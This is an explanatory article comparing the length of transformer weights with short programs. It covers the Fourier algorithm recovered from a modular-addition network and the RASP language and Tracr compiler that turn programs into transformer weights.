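# Short Programs Recovered from Transformer Weights or Compiled into Them

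## Three descriptions of one network: its weights, its table of answers and a program

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a score for each symbol that might come next, or for each possible answer to a question. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A small research network typically has a few hundred thousand weights, while a commercial language model typically has billions.

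Some transformers compute functions that a programmer could write in a line or two. Researchers have analysed small trained networks and found recognisable algorithms inside. The best-known example is a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. Researchers have also built compilers, such as Tracr, that turn a written program into transformer weights that carry it out. In both cases, a very long list of weights does the same job as a very short program. Comparing their lengths takes care because a network has several descriptions, and they do not all describe the same thing.

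### What a transformer computes

The addition network is a convenient example because it has the main parts of a large transformer but only one layer of each kind. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it and worked out how it operates in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign, where a and b are numbers from 0 to 112. Its output is one of 113 possible answers.

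The network first looks up each input symbol, or token, in the embedding matrix, which stores a vector of 128 numbers for each token. It then adds a vector for the token's position, taken from a second, smaller matrix. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it holds the starting value plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

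An attention layer moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads running in parallel, four of them in the addition network. At a given position, a head multiplies the stream vector by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by a second matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score per position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the values, using those attention weights, and a fourth matrix brings the average back to the full width of the stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of a head at position i is

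Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_V · W_O, summed over all positions j ≤ i,

where xⱼ is the stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. Queries, keys and values in the addition network have 32 numbers each, so a head works with a narrow slice of a 128-wide stream. The position that counts is the equals sign. The heads there gather information about a and b, and the answer comes out at the same place.

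The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its 512 units takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the stream, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. Another matrix turns the 512 outputs into a vector of 128 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. Apart from this cut-off at zero and the softmax and products in attention, the network computes only fixed weighted sums.

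The last component is the unembedding matrix, which converts the final stream vector into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Large language models repeat the attention and MLP layers many times; GPT-3, the example that Elhage and colleagues use, has 96 layers. They also rescale the stream before each layer, which the addition network does not do. But in both, every component only adds something to the stream, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Much reverse engineering relies on this sum because an investigator can examine its terms separately.

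### How long is a description?

A weight description is the number of bits needed to write down a network's weights, either in full or after compression. The full listing takes the number of weights times the bits per weight, commonly 32. Compression can greatly reduce this figure. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that round the weights to fewer bits or replace large matrices with products of thin ones, and notes that a network's true complexity can be far below what its parameter count suggests.

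A list of weights contains a good deal of information that has no bearing on what the network does, even when we require exactly the same behaviour. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the residual stream, by rotating all the matrices that interact with it, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. In a stream 128 numbers wide, such a rotation has 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 free parameters. One can also renumber the 512 MLP units in any order, which changes the list of weights but none of the answers. Specifying one order takes about 3,875 bits.

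The length of a function description is the number of bits needed to specify the network's input-output behaviour by any means. The crudest description is a lookup table, which lists the output for every possible input and exists for every function with a finite number of inputs. A program can specify the same behaviour, sometimes in far fewer bits. Below, "the gap" means the difference in length between a network's weight description and a short program for the same function.

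The theoretical limit on such shortening is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces a given object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It applies to a single object, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory, which needs a probability distribution from which the object came. A row of ten thousand ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first ten thousand digits of π look patternless, but they also have low complexity because a short program generates them. Both examples come from *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008). Shaw and colleagues apply the definition to functions, taking the complexity of a function to be the length of the shortest program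 that computes it. When a function has finitely many inputs, the two definitions differ little, because one can list its outputs in a fixed order of inputs and treat the list as the object.

The phrase "in a fixed language" matters because a function that takes one line in Python may take a page in another language. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can change an object's complexity, and Grünwald and Vitányi give a short proof. Suppose a Java compiler written in LISP has length c. The compiler followed by the shortest Java program that prints an object is a LISP description of that object, so the object's complexity in LISP is at most its complexity in Java plus c. Swapping the languages gives a similar bound in the other direction. The constants depend only on the two languages, so they stop mattering for long enough objects.

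The constant matters a lot for short strings. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) says that it can be arbitrarily large in practice, which makes complexity estimates for short strings unstable. Grünwald and Vitányi go further and consider it not very meaningful to say only that an object has complexity b. Anyone who measures a one-line program in bits should therefore name the language and should not draw conclusions from small differences.

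No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A short program for an object gives an upper bound on the object's complexity, but in general there is no way to tell whether a shorter program exists. This applies to every program that researchers have recovered from a transformer.

### Addition modulo 113, counted in bits

Nanda and colleagues give the shape of every matrix in the addition network. The counts below are calculated from those shapes and do not appear in their paper.

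| Part of the network | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (113 numbers and the equals sign) | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Position embedding | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention (four heads, four matrices each) | 16 × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| MLP input matrix and constants | 512 × 128 + 512 | 66,048 |
| MLP output matrix and constants | 128 × 512 + 128 | 65,664 |
| Unembedding | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
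| Total | | 226,688 |

At 32 bits per weight, the full listing takes 7,254,016 bits, or a little under one megabyte.

The lookup table needs one entry for each pair of inputs, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Each entry is one of 113 possible answers, so it takes log₂(113), or about 6.82 bits. An entry can take a fraction of a bit because the whole table can be written as a single 12,769-digit number in base 113, and we count the length of that number in binary. The table takes about 87,000 bits, about 83 times shorter than the listed weights.

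The program is (a+b)%113, where % gives the remainder after division, as in Python and many other languages. It has nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character, which makes it about 1,200 times shorter than the table and about 100,000 times shorter than the weights.

The published figures show that the program matches the network on every input. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, which it answers correctly, and tested it on the remaining 8,900 or so. The loss on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. This loss averaged 0.00000024 on the test pairs, for a total of about 0.002. A single wrong answer would have added at least 0.69, so the network must have answered every test pair correctly.

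The 72-bit program needs an interpreter, and a sceptic may ask to count that too. The weights also need code to carry out the matrix multiplications described above, and the table needs a few lines to find the right entry. A full Python interpreter is much larger than the table's 87,000 bits, but this program only needs an evaluator that handles addition and remainders. Even if the evaluator took a generous 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, it and the expression together would be less than a tenth the size of the table. The comparison fails if someone designs the language afterwards and gives it a one-symbol instruction for the function under study, since any function can be made one symbol long that way.

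The drop from 7.25 million bits for the weights to 87,000 for the table accounts for nearly 99% of the gap between the weights and the program, but it has nothing to do with addition. If a network of the same size reproduced a 113-by-113 grid of random answers, its weights would still take 7.25 million bits and its table 87,000. The factor of 83 mostly reflects how large a network the experimenters chose to train. If they had doubled every width, the network would have had 846,592 weights and the factor would have been about 311, with no change in the function. Even if the weights were rounded to one bit each, which might well stop the network from working, they would take 2.6 times as many bits as the table.

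The drop in size from the table to the program is different, as a counting argument that Grünwald and Vitányi set out for strings shows. Any language has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ strings that short. There are 113 to the power 12,769 possible 113-by-113 grids of answers, or roughly 2 to the power 87,000, so almost none of them can have a program under 100 bits. If a grid does have one, in a language that nobody chose to suit it, the grid follows a rule.

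Early in training, the network answered the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. Its list of weights and the table of its answers, right and wrong, were exactly as long then as they are now, but the expression (a+b)%113 did not yet describe the network.

The weights do have a short description, in a sense. On a machine that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the training script and its random seed regenerate all 226,688 numbers, and such a script might run to a few thousand characters. But the script describes how the weights were produced, and a reader would have to run 40,000 rounds of training to learn what they do. The script is also short because it can compute its training examples from the expression (a+b)%113. If the answers in the grid had been drawn at random, the script would have to contain the ones it trained on.

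Two features of the example do not carry over to transformers in general. First, the table is short because there are few possible inputs. For a classifier of million-pixel photographs, a case discussed in the 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, the table would be far longer than the weights. Second, the experimenters already knew the program because they had set addition as the task. The expression reproduces the network's answers but not its method, which uses sines and cosines.

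### Three views on how general the gap is

One view is that training usually produces networks that implement short programs, and that where nobody has found such a program, the network is probably just hard to read. An opposing view is that this happens mostly in small networks trained on tasks that already had a short rule. A third view is that the gap in length between a network and its short description has no single size, because the length of the description depends on whether it must account only for the network's answers or also for its exact scores, its mistakes and the steps by which it computes them.

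## How a small transformer adds by rotating around a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the addition network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It scores every possible answer by how close that answer's angle is to the total. Its answers match the expression (a+b)%113, although no part of the network divides by 113 and keeps the remainder.

### Numbers as angles

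Adding modulo 113 is the same as adding angles on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0. A pointer that starts at mark a and moves forward b marks lands on a+b. If it goes past mark 112, it continues from 0, which subtracts 113 without an extra step.

The numbers can appear out of order around the dial. At frequency k, adding one to a number turns the pointer by k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Since 113 is prime, each number gets its own mark for every k from 1 to 112. Frequencies k and 113 − k produce mirror-image dials, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies. The network uses five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies.

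The network represents a point on a dial by its two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The embedding matrix supplies these coordinates for a and for b at each key frequency. The attention and MLP layers multiply them together and combine the products by the angle-addition identities of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

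These are the coordinates of a+b. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them and this last step needs only a weighted sum. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other c. The logit of c is the sum of its scores over the five frequencies, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

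### One sum with two frequencies

For example, 60 + 58 is 118, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, the position of 60 is 14 × 60 = 840 marks round the dial, or seven full turns and 49 marks. The position of 58 is 812 marks, or seven turns and 21 marks. Adding 49 and 21 gives 70 marks, which is the position of 5, since 14 × 5 = 70. At frequency 35, 60 and 58 are at marks 66 and 109. Their total is 175, or one turn and 62 marks, which is again the position of 5.

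The network works with coordinates, which at frequency 14 are (−0.914, 0.405) for 60 and (0.392, 0.920) for 58. The first identity gives (−0.914 × 0.392) − (0.405 × 0.920) = −0.731, the cosine of an angle of 70 marks, and the second gives its sine, −0.682. The table shows the scores of the right answer and two wrong ones.

| Candidate c | Score at frequency 14 | Score at frequency 35 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
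| 5 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 0.9985 | −0.9904 | 0.0081 |
| 21 | 0.9938 | 0.9616 | 1.9554 |

At frequency 14 alone, 13 scores within 0.0015 of the right answer, because eight steps at that frequency add up to 112 marks, one short of a full turn. The second frequency rules out 13 by putting it on the far side of the dial. But 21 is close to the right answer on both dials and trails by only 0.045. A third frequency, 52, gives 21 a score of −0.65, which rules it out. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, apparently a slip, and draw the same conclusion.) The closest rivals are then 53 and 70, which score 2.47 out of a possible 3. With all five key frequencies, equally weighted, the right answer scores 5 and no rival scores more than 2.59.

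One frequency is enough to get every answer right, since the right candidate always has the highest score, though only by a margin of 0.0015. With a margin that small, the network has to multiply all its scores by a large number before the softmax gives the right answer a high probability. To reach the addition network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a single frequency would need a multiplier of about 10,000, while the five equally weighted frequencies need about 7. Large multipliers require large weights, which the training procedure penalises. The number of frequencies can stay small even for a large modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a theorem that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for reasonable margins is only proportional to the logarithm of the modulus.

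### The evidence in the weights

Finding sines and cosines in a network is informative only if the network uses few frequencies, because every function of a number from 0 to 112 is a sum of waves at 56 frequencies plus a constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out this standard fact for modular arithmetic, and *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes the equivalent for functions of two numbers that depend only on their sum. A matrix of random numbers would have components of similar size at all 56 frequencies, but the embedding matrix has sizeable ones at only six, and the later layers make significant use of five.

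Some of the multiplication happens in the attention heads. Each head divides its attention between a and b, with almost none left for the equals sign. The share that goes to a is close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, and this form explains about 98% or more of the variance in every head. In two heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, the values being averaged are waves of the same frequency, so multiplying attention weight by value produces terms such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). The other two heads both work at frequency 42 with opposite signs, so their variations cancel, and together they just amplify all five frequencies. The MLP therefore has to compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Of its 512 units, 433 have over 85% of their variance explained by products and squares of sines and cosines at a single frequency. A later section returns to the harder question of how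 units that only set negative inputs to zero can multiply.

Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get a single map from 512 units to 113 logits. They could leave out the residual stream's direct route around the MLP because cutting it changed no answers, although the loss rose to between 7 and 9 × 10⁻⁷. The map could depend on up to 113 independent directions, but it depends on approximately ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The part of the map outside these ten has less than 0.55% of the whole map's norm.

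That result shows which directions the output layer reads, but not what the MLP writes along them. So the researchers measured the signal along each of the ten directions over all pairs of inputs. In each direction, a single term, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the signal's variance. They then fitted all 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million, with a sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). This fit had only five adjustable coefficients and explained 95% of the variance. For comparison, if a network gave every right answer the same high logit and every wrong answer the same low one, as a lookup table might, the variance would be spread evenly over the 56 frequencies, and the best five cosines would explain only about 9%.

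### What happens when parts are replaced or removed

A formula that explains 95% of the variance could still miss what decides close cases. Replacing or deleting parts of the network tests this directly. The losses below are averages over the pairs the network never saw in training, except for the last line, which is the logarithm of 113.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
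| Logits replaced by the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All but the key frequencies removed from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 433 MLP units replaced by their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MLP output restricted to the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ten directions removed from the MLP output | 5.27 |
| Equal probability for all 113 answers | 4.73 |

Replacing the logits with the formula reduces the loss to a fifth of its original value. Every answer was already right, so the lower loss comes from greater confidence in those answers. This suggests that the unexplained 5% acts as noise on unseen pairs. The test doesn't show whether that 5% helps on the pairs the network trained on. It also covers only the end of the computation, and networks trained on this task sometimes reach logits of this form by a different internal route.

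The deletions show that the key frequencies are necessary as well as sufficient. Without the ten directions, the network does slightly worse than a uniform guess, and removing any one key frequency from the logits raises the loss significantly. Removing the other 51 improves performance slightly. These results are not fully independent of the 95% fit, since deleting the key frequencies removes most of the variation in the logits, but they do rule out a small leftover component as the source of the answers.

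Replacing the 433 units comes closest of these tests to checking the method itself, because it intervenes before the output layer. The loss rises by only 3%, but the other 79 units were left unchanged, so the test does not show that the formulas could run the network on their own.

Four more networks trained from different random starting weights gave similar results, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data, and found some version of the algorithm in every network that was trained with a penalty on large weights and learned to answer unseen pairs. How well the cosine formula fit varied a good deal, though. A network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies and answered more than 99.95% of pairs correctly,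 but the formula explained 63.9% of the variance in its logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, had five to nine key frequencies, and their embedding matrices were not sparse.

At smaller moduli, a few frequencies can be a large share of those available. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeats the deletion test at modulus 31, which has only 15 frequencies. Networks trained in the usual way needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, and networks trained with an alternative learning rule needed 9.3.

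### How the units combine: the account of 2026

Nanda and colleagues showed which signals the MLP produces, but not how hundreds of imperfect units combine to produce a clean signal. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a simpler network with no attention and a single hidden layer of 512 units, trained on all pairs modulo 23. Each unit adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is then multiplied by an output weight for each answer c and added to that answer's score.

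After training, a unit's input weights trace a single cosine wave, cos(wa + φ), where the phase φ is the wave's shift. Its output weights trace a wave of the same frequency with exactly twice the shift, cos(wc + 2φ). To explain the doubling, He and colleagues use a calculation in which the unit squares its input instead of cutting it off at zero. This substitution is reasonable because every answer stayed right when they made the same change in the trained network, whereas replacing the cut-off with a cube or a straight line reduced accuracy to about 4%.

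The sum of the two input waves is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

Squaring the last factor doubles its angle and gives a wave in w(a+b) + 2φ. Multiplying that by the output wave, which has the same shift of 2φ, produces a term in which the shifts cancel. Up to a constant, the unit's contribution to the logit of c is

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2·cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)].

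The first term in the brackets is the score from the Fourier algorithm. The other two are errors that, unlike the first term, depend on the phase φ. The phases of units with the same frequency are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel in the sum while the correct terms reinforce each other. He et al. call this majority voting.

The factor in front depends on a−b and does not cancel. For some pairs it is close to zero, so all the units of that frequency contribute almost nothing, and other frequencies must supply the answer. Even when every frequency is present in equal strength, the factor leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, the proof gives the right answer, 12, a logit of 10.5 in suitable units. The wrong answers 6 and 18 get 4.75 each, and all the others get −1. The right answer has the highest logit by a wide margin, but He and colleagues rightly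 call the result a "flawed indicator".

The transformer seems to have less of this flaw. If its signals carried the same squared factor, a pure cos(w(a+b)) would explain only two thirds of their variance by the formula above, but the measured figures were all above 93%. The transformer also uses only five frequencies, while the simpler network uses all 11 that exist at modulus 23. He and colleagues found that using all of them is the most efficient arrangement for a fixed number of units. With 128 hand-set units, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even use of all frequencies in a generalised version of the task. The transformer's use of five frequencies therefore depends on its architecture and training, not on the requirements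 of modular addition, and which ones appear depends on the random starting weights.

The exact proof covers squaring units and an idealised network in which phases and frequencies balance perfectly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to real networks by proving that units with the ordinary cut-off and random phases also compute the right sum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Both proofs show that weights of this form work, but not that training must find them. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) showed that training can fail to find such weights for a single unit, by constructing starting weights from which the unit switches off for good with its weights spread evenly over all frequencies. This limits how far one can generalise the account of He and colleagues, but it doesn't contradict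 what they found in wide networks, since a single unit cannot solve the task anyway.

### The same identities in an image generator

The networks described so far receive numbers as tokens and choose from a list of answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the task to a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum.

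When each letter had one fixed picture, the model's attention layer carried waves at four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. Just before the non-linear step of the next layer, products of the waves in a and b had mostly replaced the separate waves. Kim and colleagues looked for the angle-addition identities in these products and found them with the right signs and nearly equal coefficients, explaining 87% to 96% of the variance. This evidence is somewhat weaker than in the addition network, where the ten directions came from the output weights. An image generator has no such list of output weights, so Kim and colleagues had to estimate the directions from the model's activity when they showed it the correct answer.

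With 256 different pictures per letter, the original design failed to learn the task, even when the researchers made it wider. Adding a layer before attention that clustered the pictures by letter raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 94%. In this version, the waves are strongest early in the 50 noise-removal steps and fade later. When the researchers inserted a partly noised picture of a wrong letter, the model could correct it early on, but from about step 20 it could only sharpen the wrong letter. The sums are still modular, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens in other tasks.

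### How long is the Fourier program?

The following Python function carries out the algorithm with the network's five frequencies. It assumes that cos, sin and pi are available.

```
s=lambda k,x:(cos(2*pi*k*x/113),sin(2*pi*k*x/113))
def f(a,b):
 L=[0]*113
 for k in 14,35,41,42,52:
  p,q=s(k,a);r,t=s(k,b)
  u=p*r-q*t;v=q*r+p*t
  for c in range(113):
   y,z=s(k,c);L[c]+=u*y+v*z
 return L.index(max(L))
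```

The program is 220 characters long, counting line breaks, or 1,760 bits. It is about a fiftieth as long as the lookup table and about 24 times as long as (a+b)%113. It also needs an evaluator that can handle sines and cosines, which takes more code than one for remainders.

Very little of the program's length is specific to this network. Naming the five frequencies takes about 22 bits, because there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five out of 56. The function weights the five equally, which is enough to get every answer right. Matching the network's logits as closely as the published fit does would also require five coefficients, which add 40 bits at eight bits each or 160 bits at 32 bits each. The rest of the program would be the same for any network that uses the algorithm with this modulus. If a network used all 56 frequencies, its program would be three characters shorter, because range(1,57)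 is shorter than the list of five.

A shorter Fourier program, at 81 characters or 648 bits, scores each candidate c directly by cos(2*pi*k*(a+b-c)/113). But it adds a and b as ordinary numbers before taking any cosine, which the network never does. Once a program has computed a+b, it doesn't need cosines, because it can simply take the remainder after dividing by 113.

The recovered mechanism is therefore not the shortest known description of the function. The Fourier program doesn't improve the upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, because the 72-bit expression (a+b)%113 already gives a lower one. But the Fourier program describes the network far better, since it correctly predicts which directions the output layer reads and which deletions destroy the answers, and (a+b)%113 predicts neither. It still omits which units work at which frequency, the phases of their waves, and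 the 79 units that no single frequency describes well, and it leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

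## How a compiler turns a written program into transformer weights

Researchers found the Fourier algorithm by working backwards from 226,688 weights. A compiler works in the other direction, turning an algorithm written by a programmer into weights that carry it out. Because the program is already known, one can compare its length with the length of the weights without reverse engineering.

### RASP, a language for transformers

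*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), the language that most of these compilers build on. A RASP program works on whole sequences at once, starting with two built-in ones, `tokens` and `indices`. For the input "hey", `tokens` is h, e, y and `indices` is 0, 1, 2. Every operation produces another sequence of the same length. The functions that produce these sequences are called s-ops (sequence operators).

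An elementwise operation computes the value at each position from values at the same position, so `indices+1` gives 1, 2, 3. Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions. `select` compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries and returns a selector, a grid that marks the matching key positions for each query position. `aggregate` then averages the marked values of a third sequence. If a selector marks the first two positions and the values are 10, 20 and 30, the result is 15.

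Two lines are enough to reverse a sequence:

```
flip = select(indices, length-indices-1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For each position, `flip` marks the position at the same distance from the other end. Since it marks only one position, the average is the value there, and "hey" becomes "yeh".

| In RASP | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens` and `indices` | Token and position embeddings |
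| An intermediate sequence | Part of the residual stream |
| Elementwise operation | MLP layer |
| Selector | Attention pattern of a head |
| `aggregate` | The head's weighted average of values |

Because of this correspondence, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out, short RASP programs define functions that transformers can easily represent.

Weiss and colleagues used programs written in RASP to work out how many layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. They then trained transformers of those sizes on eight tasks, and on seven of them the best network got more than 99.5% of outputs right. With one layer fewer, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Accuracy on sorting barely fell, apparently because the smaller network had learned to count how often each symbol of its fixed alphabet occurred. A RASP program therefore gives an upper limit on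 the size a task requires, and training may find a method that needs a smaller network. Weiss and colleagues did not convert the programs themselves into weights, leaving that step to others.

### Tracr's six steps

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied that step. Their main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x":

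```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x, a, c, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph that records which operation depends on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and the final average depends on `is_x` and `indices`.

In the second step, the compiler lists the values each sequence can contain. For example, `is_x` is always 0 or 1, and for inputs of up to three symbols `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The lists are finite because the user must fix the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. The compiled network therefore handles only inputs up to that length, although the program itself has no such limit.

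The third step translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP layer, and `prevs` and `aggregate` together become one attention head. The head's query and key matrices give each pair of positions a score of 1 if it satisfies the comparison and 0 otherwise, and Tracr multiplies these scores by 100. After the softmax, a position that scored 0 gets e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, times the attention of one that scored 1, so the head in effect takes a plain average over the positions that scored 1. A selector may also select no positions, which a softmax cannot reproduce because attention weights must sum to 1. Tracr therefore requires a special symbol at the start of every input. In a head like this one, that symbol has a score of one half before the multiplication, so it receives the attention only when no other position is selected.

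The fourth step assigns the operations to layers. In Tracr's transformers, attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention. The network must compute `is_x` in an MLP layer before a head can average it, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes the average, and the second MLP layer does nothing.

In the fifth step, the compiler lays out the residual stream. A numerical variable gets one dimension, which holds its value. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the others. The stream for `frac_prevs` has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, including a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

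Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices. Until then, it works in Craft, an intermediate language that gives every dimension of the stream a readable label such as `is_x`. The finished network is a standard transformer, except that it doesn't rescale the stream before each layer.

### Sorting in four lines

A second program from Lindner and colleagues, given here with two variables renamed, sorts a list of different numbers:

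```
is_less = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(is_less)
by_place = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
sort = aggregate(by_place, tokens)
```

(They print `<=` in the first line, but this would count each number as smaller than itself and move every target one place too far. Their text describes the strict comparison.)

For the input 7, 2, 5, the first line marks, for each number, the numbers smaller than it, and `selector_width` counts the marks. The counts are two for 7, zero for 2 and one for 5, and each count is that number's place in the sorted output, counting from zero. The third line finds the number that belongs in each place, and the fourth copies it there. The output is 2, 5, 7.

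An attention head can average but not count, so Tracr computes `selector_width`, the number of marked positions, in two stages. First, a head attends equally to the marked positions and the start symbol, reading a value of 1 from the start symbol and 0 from everything else. With w marked positions, the average is 1/(1+w). The next MLP layer then converts this average to w. For the number 7, the average is 1/3, which the MLP layer converts to 2.

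### Why the weights are many and mostly zero

Tracr reserves separate, orthogonal dimensions for each variable throughout the network, even if only one layer uses the variable. Each layer reads and writes only a few of these dimensions, so most entries in its matrices are zero.

The size also depends on the vocabulary and the maximum input length. The comparison `<=` in `frac_prevs` is two characters long, but its head has to encode the answer for every pair of positions. The same program involves 10,000 pairs at 100 positions, of which 5,050 satisfy the comparison, and a million pairs at 1,000 positions.

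MLP layers with categorical inputs and outputs are lookup tables. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) has the simplest case, string copying written as an elementwise function that returns its input. Tracr compiles this function into a table that pairs every symbol with itself.

With two inputs, the table has to cover every combination. A RASP program for addition modulo 113 could fetch a and b with two selectors and then apply the elementwise expression (a+b)%113. If a and b are categorical, which is Tracr's default, the MLP layer needs a unit for each of the 12,769 pairs. Its two matrices then have at least 12,769 × (226 + 113) entries, or about 4.3 million, which is 19 times as many weights as in the whole trained network. Only about 38,000 of these entries are non-zero, and they store the lookup table without using sines or cosines. If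 the programmer declared a and b as numbers, the network could add them first and would only need a table of the 225 possible sums.

### Compressing the compiled networks

Lindner and colleagues tested how much of the residual stream their networks need. They replaced the stream with a narrower one and trained a single matrix to translate between the two whenever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. The compiled weights stayed fixed. Training penalised differences from the original network in the final output and in every layer's output.

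For `frac_prevs`, the stream shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of accuracy, and performance suffered only below that. At 8 dimensions, the compression kept mostly separate directions for the symbol x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, although x and `is_x` overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. It dropped the symbols a, b and c, which the program never needs to tell apart, and the positions shared dimensions. By contrast, principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions with the most variation, retained features that the task doesn't need.

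The sorting network also compressed well, with accuracy close to 100%. But its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`. The compiled network gives each possible target its own dimension, while the compressed network appears to store the target as a single number. The compressed network therefore still computes what the four-line program describes, but not exactly in the way the compiler's labels indicate. This happened even though training could change only one matrix and the objective penalised such departures.

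### What compilation proves

Anyone with the source code, the compiler and its settings can regenerate the compiled weights exactly, so together these are a short description of the weights. The source of `frac_prevs` has 95 characters, or 760 bits at eight bits per character, and the sorting program has 150 characters, or 1,200 bits. The compiler is much longer than either program and may be longer than the weights of a tiny network, but its length is fixed, while the list of weights grows with the vocabulary and the input length.

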